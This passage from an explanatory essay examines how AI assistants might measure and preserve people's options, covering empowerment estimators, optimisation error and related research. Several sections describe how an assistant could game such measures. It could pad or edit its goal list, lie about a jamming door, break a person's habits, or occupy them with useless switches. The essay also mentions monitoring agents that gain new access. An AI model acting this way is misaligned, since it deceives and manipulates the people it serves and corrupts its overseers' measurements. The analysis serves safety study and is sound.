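Even a penalty that no helper could get around would protect people only indirectly, because it measures the robot's loss of options. When a vase breaks, everyone loses the use of it, so the robot's loss is a fair guide to people's. In the corridor, though, the trolley across the door of room 2 took an option only from the person. A person could also lose influence over what happens in a place that remains easy to reach.

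In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that AI systems should preserve people's long-term ability to control their own lives. Doing what people intend isn't enough, they argue, because an AI can change what people intend. An assistant that recommends actions might gradually remove choices from consideration until a person wants only one thing, a wish it could then fulfil perfectly and more easily than before.

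Mitelut and colleagues want designers to penalise a loss of agency separately from the reward for doing what people want, because if agency were just one more human preference, the AI could satisfy that preference by weakening it. They report that in their simulations, a truthful AI system that only recommends actions and never coerces anyone can drastically change a person's values, even if its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. One remedy they suggest is a fixed limit on how much an AI may influence values.

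Their case for a separate penalty is stronger than their account of who would apply it. They expect that AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether people are losing agency, because people will be less able to predict the effects of these systems' actions. But an AI that misjudges a person's future options would also misjudge its own penalty. They also discuss the objection that no computer could evaluate this for everyone.

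Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, describe agents that take account of what others will be able to do after them. One version uses a list of tasks that other people might want to carry out, with a probability for each. When the AI finishes, its reward is

own reward + *c* × total probability of the tasks that others can now start

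The number *c* is a "caring coefficient". (The full formula also discounts the second term.) In one example, a robot chef works in a shared student kitchen, where three of ten equally likely tasks need milk. If the chef uses the last of the milk, the total falls from 1 to 0.7. With *c* = 5, the chef loses 1.5 points, so it leaves some milk unless using it all earns it more than 1.5 points.

This method protects other people's options directly, but it counts only whether they can start a task. A student with milk and a broken oven can start a cake but can't finish it. Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that weights each task by its value in the state the AI leaves behind, which could account for whether the task can be finished.

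Another version uses estimates of how well off other people will be. It can reward the AI for improving their prospects, or penalise it only for making them worse than they were at the start. The penalty uses a starting-state baseline, so the AI has a reason to prevent losses it didn't cause. This would be less of a problem in the sushi restaurant than before, because a robot that counted the diner's interests would have a reason to leave the dish on the belt. Taking it would make the diner worse off.

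Both versions need information that relative reachability doesn't: which tasks people may want to do, or how much they value different outcomes. Someone also has to decide how much each person counts. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a garden where an AI, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses Alice's flowers, and she loses 20 points if anyone walks on them. The AI gives Bob's interests the same weight as its own. If it gives Alice's interests no weight, it walks through the flowers. With a weight of 1, it goes round them. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps everyone out, so Bob has to take the long way too.

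## Can option volume be estimated well enough to optimise?

An assistant that enlarges or protects a person's options has to estimate them for every situation it might bring about. This takes a lot of computation even in a small maze. An agent that can step in four directions or stay still has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences of actions over ten steps, and each extra step multiplies that number by five.

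If nothing in the maze depends on chance, a program can avoid listing the sequences. It marks the squares one step away, then the squares one step from those, and after ten rounds it has found at most 221 squares. This shortcut doesn't work when chance is involved, because the program then needs the probability of each sequence ending on each square. A table of those probabilities would have more than two billion entries, and the assistant would need a new table for every starting point. Letting the agent react to what it sees along the way makes the calculation larger still. Salge and colleagues expected this refinement to change little in most cases.

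### The exact method for small channels

When the table is small enough to write down, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds its capacity. Blahut and Arimoto each published it in 1972. It searches for the mix of actions that carries the most information into the outcome:

1. Start with every action equally likely.
2. Work out how often each outcome occurs under the current mix.
3. Give each action *a* a score *d*, which measures how distinctive its outcomes are: *d* = average of log₂ (chance of the outcome after *a* / overall chance of the outcome).
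4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2^*d*, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the result barely changes.

The average of *d* over the current mix is the mutual information, and it rises towards the capacity.

In the corridor where the door of room 3 jams half the time, trying room 1 or room 2 scores 2 bits if the person is equally likely to stay put or to try any one of the three rooms. Staying put scores only 1.42 bits, because a person in the corridor may instead have tried room 3 and found the door jammed. Trying room 3 scores 1.21 bits. The algorithm therefore shifts probability towards trying rooms 1 and 2.

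| | Stay | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.656 bits |
| After one update | 20.6% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 1.699 bits |
| After two updates | 21.5% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 16.9% | 1.700 bits |
| Final mix | 23.1% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 15.4% | 1.700 bits |

The algorithm also gives bounds on its error, because the capacity always lies between the average score and the highest score. After one update, the capacity must be between 1.699 and 1.764 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a similar check on their random environments and calculated the capacities to within 0.00000002 bits.

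Methods that need less computation lack this guarantee. Du and colleagues note that Blahut–Arimoto becomes impractical for long horizons or many possible states and actions, and an assistant that learns while a person uses it needs an estimate at every step.

### Cheaper estimates and their errors

One alternative is to try a sample of action sequences. In their gridworld, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs, called rollouts, from each situation and took the logarithm of the number of different end states.

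Random sampling misses states that can be reached only by a long, precise sequence of steps. On an open grid, only one of the 9,765,625 ten-step sequences takes the agent ten squares north, and a sample of 1,000 random sequences has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. The count of reachable states is therefore too low, and the error is larger in open spaces than in a small room, where random steps soon cover every square. An assistant using this count would undervalue places that offer distant options.

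Sampling can also produce estimates that are too high when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a machine has four buttons, and pressing any of them displays a random number from 1 to 100. If a researcher presses each button once, there is a 94 per cent chance that all four numbers differ. Each button then appears to produce its own number, which would mean 2 bits of control, but the true value is zero. Pressing each button more times would correct this error.

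The lunar lander copilot needed a faster method, so Du and colleagues simulated 10 random trajectories for each state and measured the variance of the craft's final positions, which is the average squared distance from their mean. They compared this proxy with known empowerment values for a swinging pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum stood upright.

Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Two places 100 metres apart have a variance of 2,500 square metres, while eight places spread evenly over 10 metres have a variance of about 11. A person who can reliably choose among them has 1 bit of empowerment in the first case and 3 bits in the second. The proxy also counts movement that nobody controls. A gust that throws a craft 50 metres left or right at random gives a variance of 2,500 square metres but no empowerment. Du and colleagues acknowledge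 that their proxy relies on noise being the same in every state and small compared with the effect of the actions.

They also tried the proxy in their gridworld, where they could compare it with the sampled count. With the proxy, the person took 8.79 steps to reach the goal instead of 5.24 when starting in a corner, and 6.71 instead of 4.8 when starting in the centre. The proxy occasionally led the assistant to block the goal, and the success rate for corner starts fell from 100 to 99 per cent.

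A variational lower bound replaces the table of chances with a guesser. The guesser is a model that sees the outcome and assigns a probability to each action that might have caused it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Mohamed and Rezende (2015) with bringing this method to research on agents that seek control. The bound is

information ≥ uncertainty about the action + average of log₂ *q*

where *q* is the probability that the guesser gave to the action the agent really took. With four equally likely actions, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the guesser always gives the right action a probability of 0.9, the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.9 = 1.85 bits. If it gives every action 0.25, the bound is zero.

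A poor guesser or a poor mix of actions can only lower the bound, but the gap between the bound and the true value may differ between situations. Suppose one plan gives a person 3 bits and another gives them 2, but the guesser is more accurate for the second plan, so the bounds are 1.5 and 1.9. An assistant that maximises the bound chooses the worse plan. The guarantee also applies only to the true average. A guesser can be more accurate on the data it learned from than it is in general, so the researcher has to calculate the bound on new data.

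Contrastive estimates use a matching test instead. A neural network sees a situation, the action taken there and a batch of possible later states, one of which really followed. It learns to give the real one a higher score than the others, which come from other runs. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced the version that Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapted for text. With *K* states in the batch and a score *f* for each, the bound on the information is

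average of log₂ [e^*f*(real state) / average of e^*f* over all *K* states]

The real state is one of the *K*, so the average in the denominator is at least 1/*K* of the numerator. The fraction is therefore at most *K*, and the bound is at most log₂ *K*. Song and colleagues used batches of 256, which limits the bound to 8 bits. A person who could reliably produce any of 1,024 outcomes would have 10 bits, but the bound would still be at most 8.

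The ceiling can matter even when the person's control is small. The network learns one score that uses the action and one that doesn't, and the estimate is the average difference between them. If the starting situation alone is enough to pick the real state out of 256, the matching test is already close to its ceiling, so learning what the action adds improves the network's result little. The estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a finite batch can bias it, and their estimate was too high in one game (0.149 bits against a true 0.134) and too low in another (0.223 against 0.295).

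### What a person could do and what they usually do

Contrastive estimators learn from what people did, so they measure effective empowerment rather than capacity. Someone in the corridor with four places within reach has an empowerment of 2 bits, but if they always go into room 2, their effective empowerment is zero, because an observer can already predict both the action and the outcome. Unlocking room 4 would raise their empowerment to 2.32 bits and leave their effective empowerment at zero.

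Yang and colleagues blur the distinction between capacity and empowerment under an agent's actual policy. In their example of two agents in locked rooms, they write that the agent with a key has more effective empowerment even if it never chooses to leave. That is true of capacity, but their formula uses the actual policy, under which an unused key adds nothing.

Effective empowerment therefore depends on whose behaviour the researcher combines. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if a person's goal fully determines how they act in each state, all the information in their actions comes from differences between goals. A hundred visits to the corridor could show 2 bits if the errands differed, but would show none if the errand were always the same. A person who flips coins to choose a door also scores higher than one who knows where they are going. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment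 could thus earn more reward by making a person less predictable, without giving them any new options.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a reason to use the measure anyway. It proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment is a lower bound on a constant times the square of a person's expected reward, averaged over possible goals. The proof assumes that people's goals cover all states evenly and that every state is reachable. Song and colleagues restate the result and also assume that the agent chooses better actions more often. Because this is only a lower bound, a person with low effective empowerment may still expect a high reward.

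### An estimator for language-model agents

Song and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents that read and write text, such as a language model browsing the web. Counting states doesn't work there, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. If every description is unique, a counting method treats each one as a new state and never records two different actions in the same state. In a grid game with reworded descriptions, exact counting gave an average of 0.011 bits, but the true figure was 0.134.

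The method, called EELMA, first passes each piece of text through a pretrained language model that turns it into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small network then compresses each list to 32 numbers. The contrastive estimator works on triples of what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw some steps later. It never uses the agent's goal or reward.

Song and colleagues tested it in grid games and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, because they could calculate the true values there. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means both rank the states in the same order. The agent scored very low when fixed boxes enclosed it, higher when it had a way out, and highest when it could move the boxes.

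The results with reworded text are less clear. In the main results, the typical error for the reworded Tower of Hanoi is 0.127 bits, slightly lower than with fixed wording. But in an appendix, the average estimate is 0.025 bits, which is 0.27 below the true average of 0.295. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the appendix describes a substantial loss of accuracy.

The estimates also depended on how well the agent played. When the agent was not told to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, although the rules and available moves were the same. This is useful for measuring an agent's skill, as Song and colleagues wanted to do, but a designer who wants to know what options a person has would need to separate those options from the person's skill.

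They then tested four language models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. On the code-hosting site, the forum and the shop's administration pages, models with higher estimates tended to earn more reward, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The shop itself showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended on reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as how many different pages a model visited, had correlations of 0.16 or below. But with only 16 combinations, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.39 more than 10% of the time.

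Qwen2.5-32B scored high on the imitation Reddit forum while failing most of its tasks. In 40 per cent of its runs, it left the forum for outside pages, including the real Reddit. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, which raised their scores above those of larger models. A better estimator wouldn't necessarily remove these high scores, since the models' actions did affect what they saw next.

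The highest-scoring moments matter more for safety. In one version of the shop's administration site, the agent had to find a username and password and log in, which GPT-4o did in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones, even though logging in earned no reward. Most of the reliable difference came from the password. Song and colleagues suggest that such scores could help monitors notice when an agent gains new access, without a list of every action to watch for.

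The negative score is an error, because the true quantity can't fall below zero. The estimates for invalid logins were therefore at least 0.094 bits too low on average, about a quarter of the gap between valid and invalid logins. An error of this size may be acceptable in a monitor that flags unusual moments for a person to review. It would be riskier in an objective, where an assistant could find and repeat whatever the estimator scores too highly.

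Asking a language model to estimate empowerment directly worked much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave estimates 10 to 25 times too high, even though it had the definition and data on what had happened in each state. However, its instructions specified scores from 0 to 10, while the true values were fractions of a bit, so the scale may explain part of the error.

### What optimisation does to small errors

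An estimator can be accurate on average and still mislead an optimiser. Suppose an assistant compares plans that would each leave a person with 2 bits. The estimator is exact 99 times in 100 and 3 bits too high otherwise, so its average error is only 0.03 bits. But the assistant picks the plan with the highest estimate, so if any plans are overestimated, it will pick one of those.

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan's estimate is wrong | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
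|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03 bits |
| 10 | 10% | 0.29 bits |
| 100 | 63% | 1.90 bits |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.00 bits |

The estimator is the same in every row. The assistant does worse with a longer list of plans because the list is more likely to contain a large overestimate, and the assistant chooses the plan with the highest estimate. It would choose a 2-bit plan mistakenly estimated at 5 bits over a plan correctly estimated to give the person 4 bits. A more capable assistant can compare more plans, so it needs a more accurate estimator.

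The correlations that Song and colleagues report come from agents that had no incentive to raise the estimates, so they don't show how accurate the method would remain if an agent were trained on it. Song and colleagues consider such training promising, but warn that it could encourage agents to game the metric. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues estimate from usage records how much a person's behaviour reveals about that person's goals. They recommend using this estimate only for monitoring, arguing that rewarding a system for a measurement corrupts the measurement.

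Some of these errors are easy to reduce. If a high estimate came from a lucky sample, the assistant can simulate the plan again with new random numbers, and the estimate will usually fall. Repeating the simulation doesn't help if the model behind it is wrong.

### Errors in the model of the world and of the person

Salge and colleagues point out that an agent calculates only an approximation of its empowerment, based on its model of the world. If the model treats the jamming door as reliable, the person's empowerment is calculated as 2 bits instead of 1.70. An assistant that searches for high empowerment will tend to find places where its model is too optimistic in this way.

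Leaving facts out of the model can lower the estimate. Suppose a lever opens the left door when pushed and the right door when pulled, but on half of all days the directions are reversed. A person who knows which kind of day it is has 1 bit of control. In a model that leaves out the kind of day, the lever opens doors at random, and the estimate is zero. Salge and colleagues report a proof that ignoring such context can never raise empowerment on average.

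Hidden causes can inflate an estimate of option volume. Suppose someone reads the weather forecast and takes an umbrella on wet days. A system that learns from records of their behaviour, without seeing the forecast, will find that carrying an umbrella predicts rain, and may count this as control over the weather. Salge and colleagues avoid this mistake by defining empowerment through interventions, which means changing the action independently of everything else and observing what follows. An assistant can do this in a simulator, but with records of real people it has to know about everything that influences both the action and the outcome.

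An assistant that measures power by capability will overestimate a person's power if it overestimates how well they act. If someone with four reliable doors picks the intended one 70 per cent of the time, their power is 0.97 bits at ζ = 2, but an assistant that assumes 90 per cent estimates it at 1.70 bits. When it chooses between two control panels for the person, it will favour the one whose difficulty it underestimates. The guarantees that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove from capability apply to the real person only as far as the assistant's model of them is accurate.

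An estimate based on last month's behaviour may also be wrong because people have since changed in response to what the assistant did. Yang and colleagues keep the behaviour of the user and the bystander fixed to isolate the assistant's effect, but note that real people might adapt to repeated losses.

### The case for soft maximisation

One response to unreliable estimates is to optimise less hard. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI should maximise people's power softly. A soft maximiser chooses plans with higher estimates more often, but doesn't always choose the plan with the highest. Under one simple rule, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to 2^(*k* × estimate), where a larger *k* favours plans with higher estimates more strongly.

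Suppose an assistant has 100 plans, each worth 2 bits, and wrongly estimates one of them at 5 bits. An ordinary maximiser always chooses that plan. A soft maximiser chooses it 7.5 per cent of the time with *k* = 1, 39 per cent with *k* = 2 and 84 per cent with *k* = 3, so it gives less protection against the error as *k* rises.

The same rule also makes the assistant miss real opportunities. If the plan really were worth 5 bits, the assistant would choose it only 7.5 per cent of the time at *k* = 1. How soft the choice should be depends on whether very high estimates are usually mistakes or usually discoveries, which we can't tell from the estimates alone.

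Giving the estimate little weight also limits the harm from its errors. Du and colleagues' copilot could use a proxy based on only 10 random trajectories because the reward for landing still determined most of its behaviour.

Soft choice sometimes selects plans that the assistant correctly recognises as bad. Suppose one of the other 99 plans would leave the person with only one possible outcome (0 bits). At *k* = 1, the soft maximiser would choose it about once in 425 decisions, while an ordinary maximiser would never choose it. A designer could exclude such plans by setting a minimum for the person's options, but the assistant would have to use the same uncertain estimates to decide which plans fall below it.

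## How can the measure rise while the person gains no real control?

Better estimates would prevent only some failures. Even an assistant that serves one person and calculates that person's options exactly can raise the total without helping them. The total may include choices the person has no use for, or goals that somebody added because they were easy to achieve. The total may also leave out what the person knows and how they behave.

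### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show the problem with a small imaginary world. A person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms and wants to be in one of them. The hub also has a board with seven on-off switches that don't affect anything the person wants. In each of three steps, the person can head for a room, flip a switch or wait. A robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

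If the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable actions in each step, because they can flip any one of the seven switches or change nothing. Heading for a room changes nothing, since the doors stay shut. Each sequence of three distinguishable actions produces a different history of the board, so there are 8³ = 512 histories, and the person's empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps and then stays there. That gives 12 possible histories, and waiting in the hub throughout is a thirteenth, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. The choice of room alone would give only 2 bits, but this version of empowerment also counts when the person enters.

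A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore turns on the switches and keeps the doors shut. The table compares the two choices on other measures.

| Measure | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms the person can enter | 0 | 4 |
| Count of reachable states | 64 | 5 |
| Empowerment, whole history | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, last state only | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
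| POWER, uniform rewards, γ close to 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Effective empowerment of a person who heads straight for a room | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Capability-based power, the four rooms as goals | −∞ | 2 bits |

The switches score higher than the doors on counts, empowerment and POWER. The doors score higher on capability-based power, because its list of goals includes the rooms but not the switches. With the doors shut, the person can attain no goal on the list, so the measure is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

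Effective empowerment is also higher with the doors, but only while the person keeps trying to get into a room. If they give up and flip a random switch in each step, their effective empowerment is 8.42 bits, so an assistant trained on this measure would have a reason to keep them occupied with the board.

The result doesn't depend on the number of goals or steps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the switches always score higher than the doors if there are more switches than goals. With three steps and four rooms, two switches are enough. The gap also widens as the number of steps increases. Over ten steps, the seven switches score 30 bits and the doors score 5.36.

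Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximisation partly because any measure will probably miss some aspects of power. Soft maximisation would hardly help here, because even with *k* = 1, a soft maximiser would choose the switches 97.5 per cent of the time.

The example depends on the robot having to choose between the doors and the switches. A robot that could make both work at the same time would score highest by doing so, and the person could then enter any room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compare scores only at the starting state, and they note that adding up scores over all the states a robot visits could change the ranking. But real assistants often have to choose, because time, money and space on a control panel are limited. There are also many irrelevant choices they could offer. As the paper points out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

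### Scrambled controls

An assistant can also give a person control over the right things but connect the controls wrongly. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. Each works 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise the machine produces nothing. An observer can tell which drink the person wanted if one comes out, but learns nothing if none does. If the person is equally likely to want either drink, goal revelation (the information that the outcome gives about the person's goal) is 0.9 bits.

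Now somebody swaps the wires, so the tea button gives coffee and the coffee button gives tea. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of getting the right drink has fallen from 90 per cent to zero.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example with these numbers to illustrate that swapping which goal leads to which outcome never changes goal revelation, because the outcomes remain equally easy to tell apart. With four buttons for four rooms, there are 24 possible wirings, each with a goal revelation of 2 bits. One wiring always takes the person where they want to go, and nine never do. Maximising goal revelation therefore gives an assistant no reason to choose the correct wiring over the other 23.

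Goal revelation can even be higher under some forms of sabotage than under random service. Suppose there are four rooms, and an interface always sends the person to a random room other than the one they asked for. They never reach the room they want, but an observer can rule out the room where they end up, so goal revelation is 0.42 bits. An interface that picked any room at random would reveal nothing about their goal, although it would take them to the right room a quarter of the time. Anyone who monitors goal revelation therefore also has to check whether people succeed more or less often than chance.

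Swapping the wires also leaves counts, empowerment and POWER unchanged. Empowerment and POWER are calculated as if the person makes the best possible use of the controls, which after the swap means pressing the other button.

Capability-based power falls when the wires are swapped, provided the assistant's model of the person is right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the person keeps pressing the same button as before, which makes both capabilities zero. A person who noticed the swap would press the other button and again get the right drink 90 per cent of the time. If the assistant's model assumes that people always know how the controls work, capability-based power is the same for the swapped machine as for the original. That assumption might be nearly true of two buttons after a few cups of coffee, but it would stay false for much longer with a shuffled keyboard.

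The keyboard example comes from Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*. Shuffling the keys leaves each key with its own letter, so the information that passes from the key to the letter is the same, but the keyboard becomes much harder to use. The researchers wanted to train interfaces for people who control machines through unusual signals, such as eye movements or hand gestures, without asking what those people are trying to do. They assumed that confusing controls make people's commands less predictable, and added a second term to reward predictable commands:

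score = I(situation; command) + I(command; next state, given the situation)

The first term is high when the situation largely determines the command and different situations lead to different commands. Predictability alone would not be enough, because an interface could frustrate someone into giving the same command every time.

The remedy doesn't always work, even on a keyboard. Suppose a screen shows one of four letters, each equally likely, and the person has to type it. A skilled typist scores 2 bits on the first term, because the letter on the screen determines the key, and zero on the second, because the screen already shows what they will type. Someone so confused that they hit the four keys at random scores zero on the first term and 2 bits on the second. Both people total 2 bits. In general, the first term subtracts the unpredictability of the commands in each situation, and the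 second adds it back.

Confusion lowers the total only if the interface fails to register some commands. For example, if each key press registers only half the time, the skilled typist still scores 2 bits, but the confused one scores 1.

In practice, the score did help people. Reddy and colleagues asked 12 participants to steer a cursor to a target with a mouse whose directions were rotated by an unknown angle. The software tried up to 30 angles with each person to find the one with the highest score. Within half an hour, participants did much better than with random angles. This may be because confused users often got stuck at the edge of the screen, where some of their commands had no effect.

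The software usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees. A 180-degree rotation scrambles the controls, since every mouse movement sends the cursor the opposite way, but people could learn to use it because the reversal was consistent. The remedy therefore avoided the most confusing rotations but did not reliably choose the normal mouse.

In data from an earlier lunar lander study, better landings instead tended to go with lower scores. A software copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which weakened the link between each command and the next moment of the game. When the score measured the link between each command and the end of the game, better landings went with higher scores. Reddy and colleagues found this by comparing the scores at different time gaps with the players' true results, which an assistant that doesn't know the task wouldn't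 have. They acknowledge that choosing the gap requires knowing how far ahead people want their commands to matter.

### Who chooses the goals?

Capability-based power gives sensible results for the switches and the drinks machine because someone chose a sensible list of goals. That list can be wrong, and an AI may be able to influence it.

Suppose a person can already attain four goals with certainty, and a robot can drive them to either a clinic or a shop. The list of goals counts visiting the clinic as one goal, but it counts buying a mug at the shop as 20 goals, one for each colour available. Driving to the clinic raises the person's power from 2 bits to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, while driving to the shop raises it to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58 bits. The robot calculates this correctly and therefore drives to the shop.

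In this case the list is badly made, but nobody is manipulating it. An AI that could edit the list would raise the measure further by adding easy goals. It could replace "be in room 1" with 29 goals, one for each spot on the floor of room 1. A person who can enter any of four rooms would then have 32 attainable goals and 5 bits of power, although nothing in the building has changed. Very broad goals, such as being somewhere in the building, would also work because they are already met.

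An AI could change the list of possible goals without openly editing it, by influencing the evidence about what people might want. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. In their design, the AI's actions also affect the people it observes, and it updates its world model from those observations. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals, the amount of detail in the world model and the way the model is trained could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate results, and hence to wishful thinking.

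How much an AI can raise the measure by changing the list of goals depends on the formula. Deleting an unattainable goal doesn't change capability-based power, because that goal adds nothing to the sum. But removing hard goals can raise an average such as POWER, as well as the minimum goal revelation that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate from capability. If a person can attain two of four goals with certainty and the other two not at all, that minimum is 0.21 bits. Deleting the two unattainable goals raises it to 1 bit.

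Empowerment and simple counts don't use a list of goals, so they avoid this problem. But an AI that could decide which details of the world count as outcomes could inflate both measures in much the same way.

Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state a goal, but this repair makes the useless switches count towards the person's power again. The person can set the board to 64 different patterns in three steps, and each pattern is now a goal, so turning on the switches gives them 6 bits of power. Opening the doors gives them only 2.32 bits, because they can be in five places, the hub or any of the four rooms. Leaving the switches out of the goals would require a judgement about what matters to people, which this repair was supposed to avoid.

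Heitzig and Potham also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. The 20 mugs would then share the small weight given to wanting a mug, so splitting a goal into more variants would not raise the score. But because these weights depend on what people want, the AI could raise its score by persuading someone to give up a difficult ambition. It has no such incentive when all possible goals count equally.

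Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say their companion paper covers how a robot can game its goal list and a repair to the system's architecture. That paper did not appear to be public in early December 2026, so outsiders can't yet judge the repair.

### Options on paper

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes power as "the ability to pursue diverse goals". A person doesn't gain this ability from options they don't know about or can't use reliably.

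Suppose a robot unlocks room 4 in the corridor at night and tells nobody. The person believes the door is still locked and never tries it. Their empowerment, their POWER and the number of places they can reach all still rise.

Whether capability-based power rises depends on the model of the person. If the model includes the false belief, someone who wanted to be in room 4 wouldn't try the door, so the capability for that goal is still zero. Telling them the door is open raises it to 1, so the robot has a reason to tell them. If the model assumes that people know the state of every door, the robot gets full credit without telling anyone.

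Heitzig and Potham's model can include what people expect the robot to do. They prove that, in a simple setting with one fully rational person, a robot that maximises their measure can do no better than to commit in advance to the plan it would have followed anyway. Committing usually helps because people can plan better when they know how the robot will react. A robot that maximises empowerment has no such reason to commit, since empowerment doesn't depend on what the person believes.

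People's mistakes can also make an option less useful than it looks. Suppose a robot will permanently do either A or B, and the person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for each goal is 0.89, after a 1 per cent discount for the single step it takes. If the robot asks for confirmation, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, capability rises to 0.96 despite the delay. Asking for a second confirmation would lower it slightly from there. A robot that maximises empowerment wouldn't ask for confirmation, because its calculation leaves out human mistakes.

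Other options last only as long as the robot cooperates. A robot that keeps the key and opens room 4 on request gives the person five places, as many as if it had handed over the key. Capability-based power is 2.32 bits either way, because the robot in the model always helps. Heitzig and Potham propose assuming that the robot might break down at any step. With a 10 per cent chance that it fails before the person needs room 4, the person's power at ζ = 2 is 2.27 bits if the robot keeps the key and still 2.32 if it hands the key over. They also suggest including a small chance that the robot becomes corrupted and starts to minimise people's power. Both changes reward making the person independent of the robot, but the size of the reward depends on the probability of failure the designer chooses.

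### Changing the person

Capability-based power includes a model of how a person behaves, so it avoids counting options that the person can't use. But this means the AI can also raise the score by changing the person's behaviour.

Heitzig and Potham describe a model in which people act partly from habit and partly by choosing, with some errors, what seems best for their goal. How well people choose may depend on their situation, and Heitzig and Potham note that this gives the AI a reason to seek situations in which people choose well. Suppose a tired person facing four doors picks the intended one 71 per cent of the time. At ζ = 2, they have 1.02 bits of power. A fifth door would raise this only to 1.07 bits, because they would also make more mistakes with five doors. If a good night's sleep raised their accuracy with four doors to 87 per cent, they would have 1.60 bits.

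Most people would welcome the sleep, but the same formula would reward a stimulant with the same effect. The paper also suggests using observations to estimate how well people are choosing. The AI would then benefit when people only appear to be thinking clearly.

The AI has a stronger incentive to break habits. Suppose a person goes into room 1 out of habit half the time, regardless of their intention, and otherwise goes where they intend. They always succeed when they aim for room 1, and succeed half the time when they aim for any of the other three rooms. Their power is log₂(1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.81 bits at ζ = 2. Breaking the habit would raise it to 2 bits, while adding four more rooms would raise it only to 1.46. The AI has the same reason to break the habit if the person's mother lives in room 1 and the habit is visiting her, because the formula counts the habit only as an obstacle to other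 goals.

False beliefs can raise the score too. Suppose the door of room 3 opens on half of all attempts and the person gives up after one failure, so their chance of getting in is 50 per cent. If the AI falsely tells them that the door never jams more than three times in a row, they will try up to four times, and their chance rises to 94 per cent. The truth might also persuade them to keep trying, but if it would discourage them, the AI gets a higher score by lying.

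Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI when people's beliefs about one another's behaviour differ from its model's predictions, to discourage it from lying about that behaviour. As they describe it, the penalty wouldn't apply to a lie about a door.

Changing someone's habits or beliefs can raise effective empowerment, though it doesn't raise counts, empowerment or POWER. Measuring goal attainment doesn't remove the problem, because the person who stops visiting their mother really can attain more of the listed goals.

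A designer could score every plan using the person's habits and beliefs from before the AI acted. The AI would then gain nothing by changing them. It would also gain nothing by teaching the person to read, or by telling them that room 4 is open.

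## Is a larger set of options always better for the person who has it?

Having more options might not help a person, even if an assistant measures those options exactly, counts only the ones the person knows about and can use, and leaves the person's habits and beliefs alone. Designers use option volume as a stand-in for freedom or well-being, but more options don't always mean more of either. Economists and philosophers studied this problem long before AI researchers did. They call the options open to a person an *opportunity set*, and ask when one set offers more freedom than another.

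### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave only one way to rank finite sets. Ways of getting to work can illustrate them:

- *No choice.* All sets with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the train is as free as someone who can only drive, because neither has a choice.
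- *Expansion.* Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

If the ranking is also transitive, one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it contains more options.

The proof starts from a tie between single options, such as the train alone and the car alone. Adding the bus to both preserves the tie, so train and bus tie with car and bus. Repeating this step shows that all sets of two options tie, then all sets of three, and so on. Expansion ranks train and bus above the train alone. Adding a bicycle to both sets then ranks a set of three above a set of two, and the same step works for larger sets.

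Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a "naive" principle, but some measures used in AI amount to counting them, including empowerment when nothing depends on chance.

### A blue train and a red train

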